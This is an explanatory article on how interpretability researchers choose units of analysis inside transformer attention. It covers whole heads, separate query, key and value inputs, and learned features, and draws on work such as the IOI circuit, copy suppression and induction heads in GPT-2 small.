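# Choosing the unit of analysis inside attention when tracing model computation

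## What an attention head computes and which parts of it can be traced

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal steps by which a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Much of the work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. Each attention layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. Anyone who diagrams the model's computation has to decide what each box in the attention part represents.

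The head is the obvious unit of analysis because the architecture already defines it. But engineers design networks to run fast, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) warned that the most efficient way to write down a computation is probably not the easiest to understand. Much of the later work on tracing builds on the paper's reformulation of the attention head.

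### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose smallest version has become a standard test subject, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation. Each token has its own vector, called an embedding, with 768 entries in GPT-2 small. The model adds this to a vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into one number per vocabulary token, called a logit. A token with a higher logit has a higher predicted probability of coming next.

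Layers only add to the stream, so at any depth it equals the embedding plus everything that earlier heads and MLPs have written at that position. A researcher can therefore split what a head reads into contributions from named sources. The individual coordinates have no particular meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole 768-dimensional space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would produce a model that behaves identically. Any meaning the stream carries lies in directions, which researchers have to find.

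### One head, step by step

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Each head has four weight matrices. The query, key and value matrices (W_Q, W_K and W_V) each turn a 768-entry vector into a 64-entry vector, and the output matrix W_O turns a 64-entry vector back into a 768-entry one. If x_i denotes the residual stream at position i, the head does the following:

1. It computes a query q_i = W_Q x_i for the position that will receive information, and a key k_j = W_K x_j for that position and every earlier one. Later positions are off limits, because the model has yet to predict them.
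2. It takes the dot product of query and key, s_ij = q_i · k_j. This is the attention score. (In practice the code also divides by the square root of the head's width, here 8, a constant that the weights can absorb.)
3. A softmax turns the scores into the attention pattern: A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im). For each receiving position the weights are positive and sum to one.
4. It computes a value v_j = W_V x_j at each position and averages the values with those weights: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
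5. It multiplies the result by W_O and adds h_i = W_O r_i to the stream at position i.

Textbooks usually present the last step differently, stacking the 64-entry results of all the heads into one long vector and multiplying it by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum, W_O¹r¹ + W_O²r² + …, so the heads in a layer work independently and each makes its own exact contribution to the stream.

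### Two matrices in place of four

The query and key affect the rest of the model only through their dot product, which means one can eliminate them:

s_ij = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K.

The value and output matrices also meet only in a product, because the attention weights are ordinary numbers and slide past them:

h_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V.

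Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit. Both matrices are 768 by 768 in GPT-2 small, but their rank (the number of independent directions a matrix reads from or writes to) is at most 64, because the head's query, key and value vectors each have only 64 entries. The products are also better defined than their factors. For example, doubling W_Q and halving W_K changes every query and key but leaves W_QK unchanged.

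A toy example shows what each part of the head does. Suppose the stream has three coordinates, meaning "this token is a name", "a name should come next" and "Mary", and the head's queries, keys and values are single numbers. The text has two tokens: "Mary", with x_1 = (1, 0, 1), and a word that should be followed by a name, with x_2 = (0, 1, 0). The weights are W_Q = (0, 2, 0), W_K = (1, 0, 0) and W_V = (0, 0, 1), and W_O is the column (0, 0, 1).

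At the second position the query is 2. The keys are 1 for "Mary" and 0 for the second token itself, so the scores are 2 and 0, and the softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The values are 1 and 0, so their weighted average is 0.88 and the head writes (0, 0, 0.88). The stream at the second position is now (0, 1, 0.88), which includes information about "Mary" at the position where the model needs a name.

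In this head, W_QK has a single non-zero entry, which pairs "a name should come next" at the receiving position with "this token is a name" at the source. W_OV also has one non-zero entry, which copies the "Mary" coordinate. The head therefore selects the token by one property and copies another. Flipping the sign of W_O leaves the weights at 0.88 and 0.12, but the head then writes −0.88, which counts against "Mary". Flipping the sign of W_Q instead changes the scores to −2 and 0, so the head still copies "Mary", but with a weight of only 0.12.

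The same split produces a characteristic error in real models. In one-layer transformers without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues describe a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to the earlier "keep", and the OV circuit makes attention to "keep" raise the probability of "mind" and "bay". Neither circuit depends on all three words at once, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

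Real transformers complicate the algebra a little. They normalise the stream before each read, which multiplies it by a factor that varies with the input. Many newer models also use rotary position embeddings, which make the query and key maps depend on token positions, so W_QK alone no longer determines the score. The softmax matters more, because it makes each attention weight depend on every position the head could have attended to, while a score involves only two. A full explanation of a score can therefore still leave open why the head attended to that position more than to the others.

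### What tracing means

To trace a computation, researchers treat the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, and an edge carries one component's output into an input of another. A circuit is a subgraph they consider responsible for some behaviour. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The paper measured success by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averages 3.56 in the full model.

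The basic experiment, patching, runs the model on one sentence but overwrites a chosen activation with its value from another sentence, such as one with three unrelated names. If the logit difference falls, the answer depended on that activation. Ablation aims to remove a component's whole contribution. The crudest way is to set its output to zero, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results from this, since later layers may rely on the component's usual output as a constant. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of sentences. This erases information that varies across the set, such as which name a head is passing on, but keeps what the sentences share, such as the fact that the head is passing on a name.

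Researchers can intervene on a node or on an edge. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that overwriting a node changes what every later component receives, while overwriting an edge changes it for only one recipient. Edges are more specific and far more numerous. GPT-2 small has 9,504 possible edges from one head to another in a later layer, or 28,512 if each receiving head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately.

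The usual test of a finished circuit is faithfulness, which measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. The IOI circuit of 26 heads came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, or 87% of its performance. A high score shows that the circuit can reproduce most of the behaviour under that particular ablation, but the model may also use components outside the circuit. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three heads that copy the name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads then copied the name instead.

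### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Unlike heads and MLP neurons, features are not part of the architecture. A feature is a direction in activation space that is active on few inputs and often has a meaning we can describe. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes one in GPT-2 small that responds most strongly to tokens such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", and so presumably to Polish surnames.

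The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to approximate an activation vector x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It computes feature activations z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and then reconstructs x as W_dec z + b_dec. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the feature activations. The second penalty keeps most of them at zero.

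A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it reads a layer's input and predicts the layer's output. It can therefore replace the layer, while an SAE can only describe a vector. Most transcoders replace MLP layers. They can be very large, with 163,840 features each in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). In a blind comparison on a model with 410 million parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from an SAE.

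Transcoders make the formula for an edge simple. The direct effect of one feature on a later one at the same position is the first feature's activation times the dot product of the direction it writes and the direction the later feature reads. Both directions are learned, so only the activation depends on the prompt. When the path runs through an attention head, the formula also includes W_OV and the head's attention weight, and it takes that weight as given. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used this principle to build attribution graphs, which show the features active on one prompt, with edges for their influence on one another. The edges show what heads moved between positions but not why the heads attended there.

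### The candidate units

So there are several things a node could be. For each, one can ask which interactions it is able to show and which claims it can support. Head 9.6 of GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 6, counting from zero), one of the three name-copying heads in the IOI circuit, makes the differences concrete. From coarse to fine, the options are these:

1. The whole attention layer. An experiment at this level can establish that layer 9 matters to the answer.
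2. The whole head. Now the claim can be that 9.6 attends to a name and copies it.
3. The head's query, key and value inputs, treated as separate entry points. An edge can then record whether an earlier head affects where 9.6 attends or what it copies (researchers speak of Q-, K- and V-composition).
4. A direction or subspace inside the head. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits heads with singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into independent directions ranked by strength, and assigns different functions to different directions of 9.6. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides attention scores among subspaces and also measures how much of the score they leave unexplained.
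5. A learned feature. Since the score is linear in the stream on each side, writing both sides as sums of features turns it into a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for bias and error, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, showed. Other researchers look for features in what the attention layer writes.
6. A learned unit that draws on several heads at once.
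7. A piece of the weight matrices that crosses head boundaries.

The last two units do not really belong on a scale from coarse to fine, because such a unit may involve very few directions and still span a dozen heads.

A finer unit of analysis is not necessarily better. Ameisen and colleagues did not use whole heads as units because large components play many unrelated roles across the range of text a model handles. But the model actually computes each head's output, and these outputs sum exactly to the attention layer's output. Learned features only approximate the model's computation. When the same researchers replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest set of features, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts, which excluded easy predictions.

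The gap is wider for attention because there is no accepted counterpart to the MLP transcoder. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the difficulty to rank. A transcoder feature is easy to describe because it writes along a single direction, whereas a head can write along as many directions as its head dimension, and its attention scores come from a matrix of similar rank. They suspect that some attention behaviours are spread over several heads, a hypothesis called attention superposition, but as of May 2026 they had no confirmed example in a real language model.

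## The whole head as one unit

Most studies of attention have used the head as their primary unit of analysis, according to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which proposes a different unit.

Head-level studies claim that a head matters to some behaviour, or that it plays a particular role in it. Patching or ablating the head gives direct evidence for the first claim. To support the second, researchers have to interpret what the head attends to and what it writes, usually on a narrow set of prompts. Several well-known role labels turned out to describe only part of what the head does.

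### Finding the heads that matter

A study usually starts with a behaviour, prompts that elicit it, and matching prompts that don't. In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues wanted each head's direct effect on the answer, meaning the influence that doesn't pass through other heads. They introduced a method called path patching for this:

1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, and store every head's output for both.
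2. Run the IOI sentence again, holding every head at its stored output except the one under test, which gets its output from the other sentence.
3. Let the MLPs recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 made the logit difference fall sharply, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 made it rise.

Testing every head this way takes at least one run per head. A cheaper ranking uses gradients. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted a formula from research on pruning, where the aim is to find heads a model can do without:

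I_h = (1/n) Σ_i | (h(x_i) − h(x_i′)) · ∂F/∂h(x_i) |

Here h(x_i) is the head's output on a prompt, h(x_i′) is its output on the altered prompt, and F is the measure of success, such as the logit difference. The product estimates how much F would change if the second output replaced the first. One backward pass gives the gradient for every head. Because of the absolute value, heads are ranked by the size of their estimated effect, whether they help or hurt.

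Both methods test heads one at a time, so they can miss heads that substitute for each other. Suppose a later layer computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), where a and b are the outputs of two heads and both equal 1, so the result is 1. Setting either output alone to 0 leaves the result at 1, and the gradient for each is 0, so each head appears unimportant when tested alone. But setting both to 0 changes the result to 0. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with this arrangement, and ranking heads by gradient found neither of them.

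### Why the head is attractive

Each head has its own softmax, which defines exactly where it attended. There are also few heads to test. GPT-2 small has 144, and one person can inspect them all by hand.

The small number of heads also makes automated searches fast. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC algorithm starts with the full graph and works back from the output, trying to remove each connection in turn. If removing a connection changes the model's predicted probabilities by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm leaves it out. With whole heads as nodes, a search for the IOI circuit took eight minutes on one graphics processor. It returned nine heads, which were enough to complete the task and were all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. The search missed the two heads that lower the score of the right answer. A lower threshold recovered them, but it also let in many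 heads that were not in the manual circuit.

A more recent argument for the head comes from model design. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted to reduce the computation that attention needs on long texts, which grows with the square of the length. One option is to use linear attention in part of the model, which needs less computation but is worse at retrieving exact details. Most hybrid models assign one type of attention to each layer. Tan and colleagues measured how much each head contributed to the right answer on a long-context retrieval task, and found that a few heads in a layer contributed heavily while many of their neighbours did almost nothing. Whole layers differed only gradually from one to the next, so comparing them gave little guidance on where to put each type.

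They therefore kept full attention only for the heads that patching had identified as critical to retrieval. Their model used seven linear heads for every full one and matched the long-context performance of a layer-by-layer design with a ratio of three to one. This is good evidence that head rankings carry useful information. But the design depends only on some heads mattering much more than others for retrieval, and it would work just as well if those heads also had other functions.

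Heads are also a little less self-contained in most current models than in GPT-2, because these models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Each head still has its own queries and attention pattern.

### The seven classes of the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit is the standard example of what head-level analysis can produce. Wang and colleagues describe a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occur twice, and output the remaining one. They sorted the circuit's 26 heads into seven classes. The table uses the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

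| Class | Heads | Where they attend | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | From "and" to the first "John" | Record at "and" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | 4 | From the second "John" to "and" | Provide the same signal by another route |
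| S-inhibition heads | 4 | From the final "to" to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name mover heads | 3 | From "to" to "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | From "to" to one or both names | Mostly take over the copying if the name movers are knocked out |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | From "to" to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |

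Earlier research had already described induction heads. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head attends from the second "A" to "B" and raises the probability that "B" comes next. It can find "B" because a previous token head has written information about "A" there. In the IOI circuit, induction heads attend in the same way, from the second "John" to the "and" after the first, but predicting "and" would not help with the task. Later heads instead use the output as a pointer to the first "John". A well-known type of head can thus serve a different purpose in a new circuit, though Wang and colleagues did not work out how the output comes to act as a pointer.

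The evidence for the labels is strongest for the name movers. They place an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name, and the more they attend to a name, the more they write in its direction (the correlation is above 0.81). Wang and colleagues also passed names through each head's OV circuit, as if the head had attended to nothing else. The same name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the duplicate token heads, the researchers relied mainly on attention patterns and skipped further checks for lack of time.

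The backup name movers are a looser group, because they are defined by their response to an intervention and their mechanisms may differ. Wang and colleagues knocked out the three name movers, looked for heads that then affected the answer, and kept the eight strongest that did not already belong to another class. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers. Two attend equally to both names, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John".

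The S-inhibition heads show a different limit of the unit, because their output carries two signals. One says which name to avoid and the other says which position to avoid. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs of these heads from specially altered sentences. Random names in the same positions left only the position signal, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. Inverting the position signal while keeping the name signal sent it to −0.99, so the model now preferred the wrong name. Across all six combinations they tried, the result was close to

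logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t,

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted name signal. In a graph of whole heads, both signals travel along the same arrow. It took new prompts to tell them apart.

The description does support a prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

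Other tests went less well. A smaller circuit, without the negative and backup heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the complete circuit came within only 0.46, so faithfulness doesn't justify including those heads. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. They found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and most of the sets they found mixed heads from several classes. The seven classes describe the main route to the answer well, but other parts of the model can still produce the answer when that route is damaged.

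### A head with two jobs in the same prompt

Each node in the IOI circuit is a head at a particular token position. The position matters when a head does different things at different points in a text. The clearest example comes from a four-layer attention-only transformer trained on ordinary text and Python code.

The task is to complete the documentation of a Python function. The function's definition lists its arguments, such as "files, obj, state, size, shape, option", and the documentation describes some of them in the same order, each after the word "param". If the last one described was "size", the model should predict "shape" after the next "param". To do this, it has to work out that "size" was the last argument described and that "shape" comes after "size" in the definition.

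Head 1.4 acts roughly as a previous token head in the definition and as an induction head in the documentation. In the definition, it attends from the comma after "size" back to "size", and a head in the next layer carries that information on to "shape". In the documentation, it attends from the latest "param" to the word that followed the previous "param", also "size". Both "shape" and the latest "param" now hold information about "size", so two heads in the last layer attend from "param" to "shape" and copy "shape" to the output.

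ACDC recovered the head but could not separate its two functions. Conmy and colleagues ran the algorithm on a graph with separate nodes for each head's query, key and value, but did not split those nodes by token position. They report that nobody could infer the two functions from ACDC's output at any level of detail they studied. Splitting the nodes by position would have slowed the search considerably because the prompts are long.

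For another task, in which GPT-2 small completes "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't" with the right pronoun, they did split the nodes by position. The resulting graph showed information about the name passing through the word "is", which a graph without positions would have hidden.

Splitting by position works well when every prompt follows the same template, since the fifth token then has the same role each time. Ordinary text has no template, so the researcher needs to know what triggers each behaviour. For head 1.4, the current token alone doesn't determine the behaviour. After a comma, the head sometimes attends to recent tokens and sometimes performs induction, apparently depending on the wider context.

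### From negative name mover to copy suppression

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small was named for its behavior on one task, IOI, where it attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's logit. This seems to hurt the model's performance, but Wang and colleagues guessed that it might help the model hedge its predictions. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues then studied what the head does across ordinary web text.

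Their answer is that head 10.7 corrects careless copying. For "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In an IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", which is also already in the text, so the head lowers its logit too. "Mary" is the right answer, but the suppression is too weak to change the model's choice.

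Some of the evidence comes directly from the weights. Let u_t be the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of token t, and let e_s represent token s after the first MLP layer. Then u_tᵀ W_OV e_s gives the head's effect on the logit of t when it attends only to s, ignoring normalisation. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, a token is among the ten that the head suppresses most when attending to it. The attention score from a position where the model is predicting t to a position containing s is u_tᵀ W_QK e_s. For 95.72% of tokens t, this score is highest when s is t itself.

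GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict them, so the head might simply be matching each token with itself. McDougall and colleagues checked this by replacing the prediction vector u_t with the input representation e_t, and found that the match was much weaker.

They then measured how much of the head's behaviour the explanation covers. At each position they kept only what the head copied from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with its average. From what was left, they kept only the part that lowered the logit of the token it came from. If D_kept is the average change in the model's predictions under this restriction, and D_removed is the change when the head's direct effect is averaged away entirely, the share explained is

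1 − D_kept / D_removed = 76.9%.

Restricting only where the head attends gave 95.2%, and restricting only what it writes gave 81.1%, so most of the shortfall comes from the second restriction. The score rose to 88.1% on the 1% of cases where removing the head did the most damage.

This is an unusually thorough account of a single head, but it leaves nearly a quarter of the direct effect unexplained and doesn't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly. A stricter version, which also limited the head's queries to the directions of predicted tokens, recovered less of the effect.

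The broader description also partly explains why the logit difference barely fell when Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers in the IOI circuit. Without the name movers, the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, had less of a "Mary" prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation by later heads to this reduced suppression. The backup heads compensate differently, because they normally attend less to a name that a name mover is already copying and attend to it more when the name movers are removed.

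Other researchers had already described "anti-induction" heads, which lower the probability of a token that would continue a repeated sequence. Head 10.7 scores higher than any other head in GPT-2 small on both this behaviour and suppression in IOI, so researchers had given two names to what seems to be one mechanism. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) objects more generally to picking a task, finding the heads that matter for it and naming them after it, because this produces a list of head types with little to show how they relate. Copy suppression answers part of that objection, but only because its discoverers studied the head outside the original task.

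### Two heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

HeadVis, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, lets researchers browse what one head does across a large sample of ordinary text. Luger and colleagues used it to revisit heads that earlier work had examined on specific tasks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, and got quite different results for two of them.

The first head was known for measuring line width. In text with fixed line lengths, it attends from one newline to the previous one, which helps the model judge when to start a new line. On ordinary text, it does at least two other things. The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so "1776" becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second token to the first. It also attends from later to earlier parts of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

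Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for token pairs with strong attention. They applied principal component analysis, which projects vectors onto the few directions along which they vary most. All three sets fell into separate clusters for newlines, years and words, which suggests that the head itself processes them differently. They regard such clusters as a source of hypotheses, because the directions with the most variance may not be the ones that affect attention.

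When researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Although the behaviour is simple, neither the attention patterns nor the features behind individual examples had given any sign of a cut-off. The label "the split-year behaviour" would have fit those examples but wrongly implied that the head also attends strongly for 1987.

The second head had seemed to select answers in multiple-choice questions. There, its query carries a feature for being about to give an answer, its key carries a feature for the correct answer, and the head copies the answer's letter. Kamath and colleagues, who described this mechanism, cautioned that their head labels apply to the prompt under study. On ordinary text, the examples that activated the head most included classifying the sentiment of a text and tracking who was speaking in a dialogue, but no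 multiple-choice questions.

This time the queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud. The features involved differed between kinds of example, but they may still be part of one behaviour. When Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights, it landed close to other features that mark content as relevant, even though these features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. One would expect this if the head treats them as cases of the same thing.

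Their best guess is that the head has one broad behaviour, which is to find content that the model has marked as relevant and copy it when the model is about to mention it. They are not fully convinced, because they checked only a handful of examples and the description is too vague to tell clearly whether a new example fits.

A third head shows why attention patterns alone can mislead. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, though one was not. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others. Yet in one ordinary text, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written features for Zambia at that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention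 to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Attention depends on the residual stream at each position, which can hold much more than the visible word.

### Polysemantic heads with and without superposition

The line-width head is polysemantic, meaning it carries out several unrelated behaviours. By one estimate, about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small are polysemantic. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablating such a head shows that it is important but not what it does. A narrow set of prompts can hide this problem because it may trigger only one of the head's behaviours.

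With MLP neurons, polysemanticity implies superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by sharing units among them. A neuron's output is a single number times a fixed direction w. If that number is 3 for both a year and a split word, the neuron adds 3w to the residual stream both times, and later components need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish the two. This is superposition because the information about each feature is spread over several units.

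Luger and colleagues point out that a head can avoid this, because it can write in many directions. Suppose its OV circuit is

W_OV = d_1 s_1ᵀ + d_2 s_2ᵀ,

where s_1 detects the first part of a year, s_2 detects the first part of a word, and d_1 and d_2 are perpendicular. Attending to the "1" of "1776" makes the head write along d_1, and attending to "interpret" makes it write along d_2. A later component that reads only d_1 receives the information about years and none of the information about words. One head has done two jobs, and no other head is needed to tell them apart.

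A polysemantic head may still be involved in superposition if some of its behaviours also depend on other heads. Luger and colleagues don't know whether this is true of the line-width head. They propose trying to build three separate heads, one for each behaviour, and checking whether the three together reproduce the original's output. If so, the original head is best understood as three units that share a set of weights.

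The answer-selection head, by contrast, might need to be analysed as one unit. If it has a single behaviour that uses many directions at once, splitting it would produce simpler pieces that don't make sense on their own.

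## Separate query, key and value inputs

Separating a head's inputs is a milder refinement than splitting the head into pieces. A head reads the residual stream through three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. An earlier head's output may strongly affect one of these reads and barely affect the others. A graph with separate query, key and value inputs can show which read it affects.

### Three kinds of composition

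Elhage and colleagues speak of composition when a later head reads what an earlier head wrote, and they name the three kinds after the input involved:

- In Q-composition, the earlier head writes at the position that is about to receive information. This changes the later head's query, and so where that position attends.
- In K-composition, the earlier head writes at a source position. This changes the key there, and so how much attention the position gets from later ones.
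- In V-composition, the earlier head also writes at a source position, but it changes the value there. Attention stays the same, and the later head moves different information.

The weights show which kinds are possible for a given pair of heads. Call the earlier head a and the later head b. The product W_QKᵇ W_OVᵃ describes how a's output enters b's keys. For the queries the product is (W_QKᵇ)ᵀ W_OVᵃ, and for the values it is W_OVᵇ W_OVᵃ. Elhage and colleagues turned each product into a score by comparing its size with the sizes of its factors, for example

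K-composition = ‖W_QKᵇ W_OVᵃ‖ / (‖W_QKᵇ‖ ‖W_OVᵃ‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They then subtracted the score that random matrices of the same shapes would get. A high score means that b can read what a writes. Whether it does so on a given prompt depends on where the two heads attend.

V-composition is the simplest kind to reason about. If the attention patterns are fixed, the two heads act like one head with attention pattern AᵇAᵃ and output matrix W_OVᵇ W_OVᵃ, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. For example, one head that attends to the previous clause and another that attends to a clause's subject could together fetch the subject of the previous clause. Q- and K-composition don't reduce to a single head this way, because the earlier head's output passes through the later head's softmax.

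Virtual heads, the paths that run through the values of two heads in succession, mattered little in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Elhage and colleagues recorded the model's attention patterns, ran it again with those patterns fixed, and found that removing the virtual heads barely changed the loss. They suspected that virtual heads would matter more in larger models, partly because the number of possible pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers.

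### The induction circuit

The same two-layer model relied heavily on K-composition, which it used to build induction heads. Take the text "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", where the model splits the surname into "Durs" and "ley". The circuit predicts "ley" as follows:

1. At "ley", a previous token head in the first layer attends to "Durs" and writes information about it into the stream.
2. At the second "Durs", an induction head in the second layer computes a query from the current token.
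3. The key at "ley" now contains information about "Durs", so it matches the query and gets a high attention score. The key at the first "Durs" contains information about "Vernon" and doesn't match.
4. The value at "ley" carries the token "ley" itself. The induction head copies it and raises its logit.

The important step is the third, in which the head matches the current token against keys that describe the previous one. If the previous token head attends only to the token just before, its contribution to the score between positions i and j is

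e_iᵀ W_QKᵇ W_OVᵃ e_(j−1),

where e_i is the embedding of the token at position i. The score is high when the token at j−1 is the same as the token at i. The value path does not need the previous token head at all.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens, each repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier occurrence, although the model could not have learned from ordinary text which random token follows which. The weights also fit the account. The matrix for the key path tended to match tokens with themselves, and the OV circuit tended to copy them. In the original chart of composition scores, each induction head appeared to draw on a single first-layer head, but a software bug had filtered out other kinds of composition. In the corrected chart, the previous token head is as important as before, and two of the induction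 heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Separating the inputs makes it possible to state and test the whole account path by path. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) first tests the hypothesis that the induction heads' values and queries depend only on the tokens at their own positions, while their keys depend only on the previous token head. On a line of song lyrics, this hypothesis included 15 paths, one for the value, one for the query and 13 for the key. The test patches all other paths into the induction heads and measures how much of the heads' effect on the loss remains. A score of 100% means that the loss stays the same on every example, and 0% means that the hypothesis does no better than ignoring the induction heads.

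### Two mechanisms behind the same edge

A graph with one input per head shows the induction circuit as an edge from the previous token head to the induction head. It would show the same edge if the previous token head supplied the information that the induction head copies.

Removing an earlier head's output can reduce a later head's contribution by the same amount whether it changes the attention weight or the value. Suppose that in two models, a late head contributes 8 to the logit of "ley" by attending to a position with weight 0.8 and copying a value worth 10. In the first model, removing an earlier head's output lowers the weight to 0.2 and doesn't change the value, so the contribution falls to 0.2 × 10 = 2. In the second, the weight stays at 0.8 but the value falls to 2.5, so the contribution is again 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.

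Both graphs have an edge with an effect of 6. With separate inputs, the first model has a key edge of 6 and a value edge of 0, and the second has the reverse. If another token replaced "ley" in the prompt, the late head in the first model would copy that token instead, while the late head in the second would still copy mostly what the earlier head had written.

### Path patching into a chosen input

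The form of path patching that found the name movers measured a head's direct effect on the output. To find out what the name movers themselves depend on, Wang and colleagues aimed the same method at one of their inputs:

1. Swap in one earlier head's output from the sentence with three unrelated names, holding the other heads fixed as before, and record the queries that the name movers compute at the final "to".
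2. Run the IOI sentence again. Give the name movers the recorded queries, but leave their keys and values as they were.
3. Let the rest of the model recompute, and measure the logit difference.

Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) noticeably lowered the logit difference by this route. When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". This is the basis for calling them S-inhibition heads and saying they act through the name movers' queries.

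The experiment shows that the query route matters, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure the key and value routes in the same way. They set the values aside because the name movers seemed to copy whatever token they attended to, and the keys because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key could hold little information about the task. Both arguments are plausible, but the evidence against these routes is weaker than the evidence for the query route.

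Working backwards, they asked the same question about the S-inhibition heads. This time, the queries had no significant direct effect and the values mattered most. Four heads stood out: two duplicate token heads and two induction heads. The researchers then patched the induction heads' keys at the word after the first "John" and arrived at two previous token heads. The circuit therefore uses all three kinds of composition in turn:

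| Earlier heads | Later heads | Input | Information carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | Induction | Key at the word after the first "John" | The word before this one is "John" |
| Duplicate token and induction | S-inhibition | Value at the second "John" | This name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| S-inhibition | Name mover | Query at the final "to" | Which name and which position to avoid |

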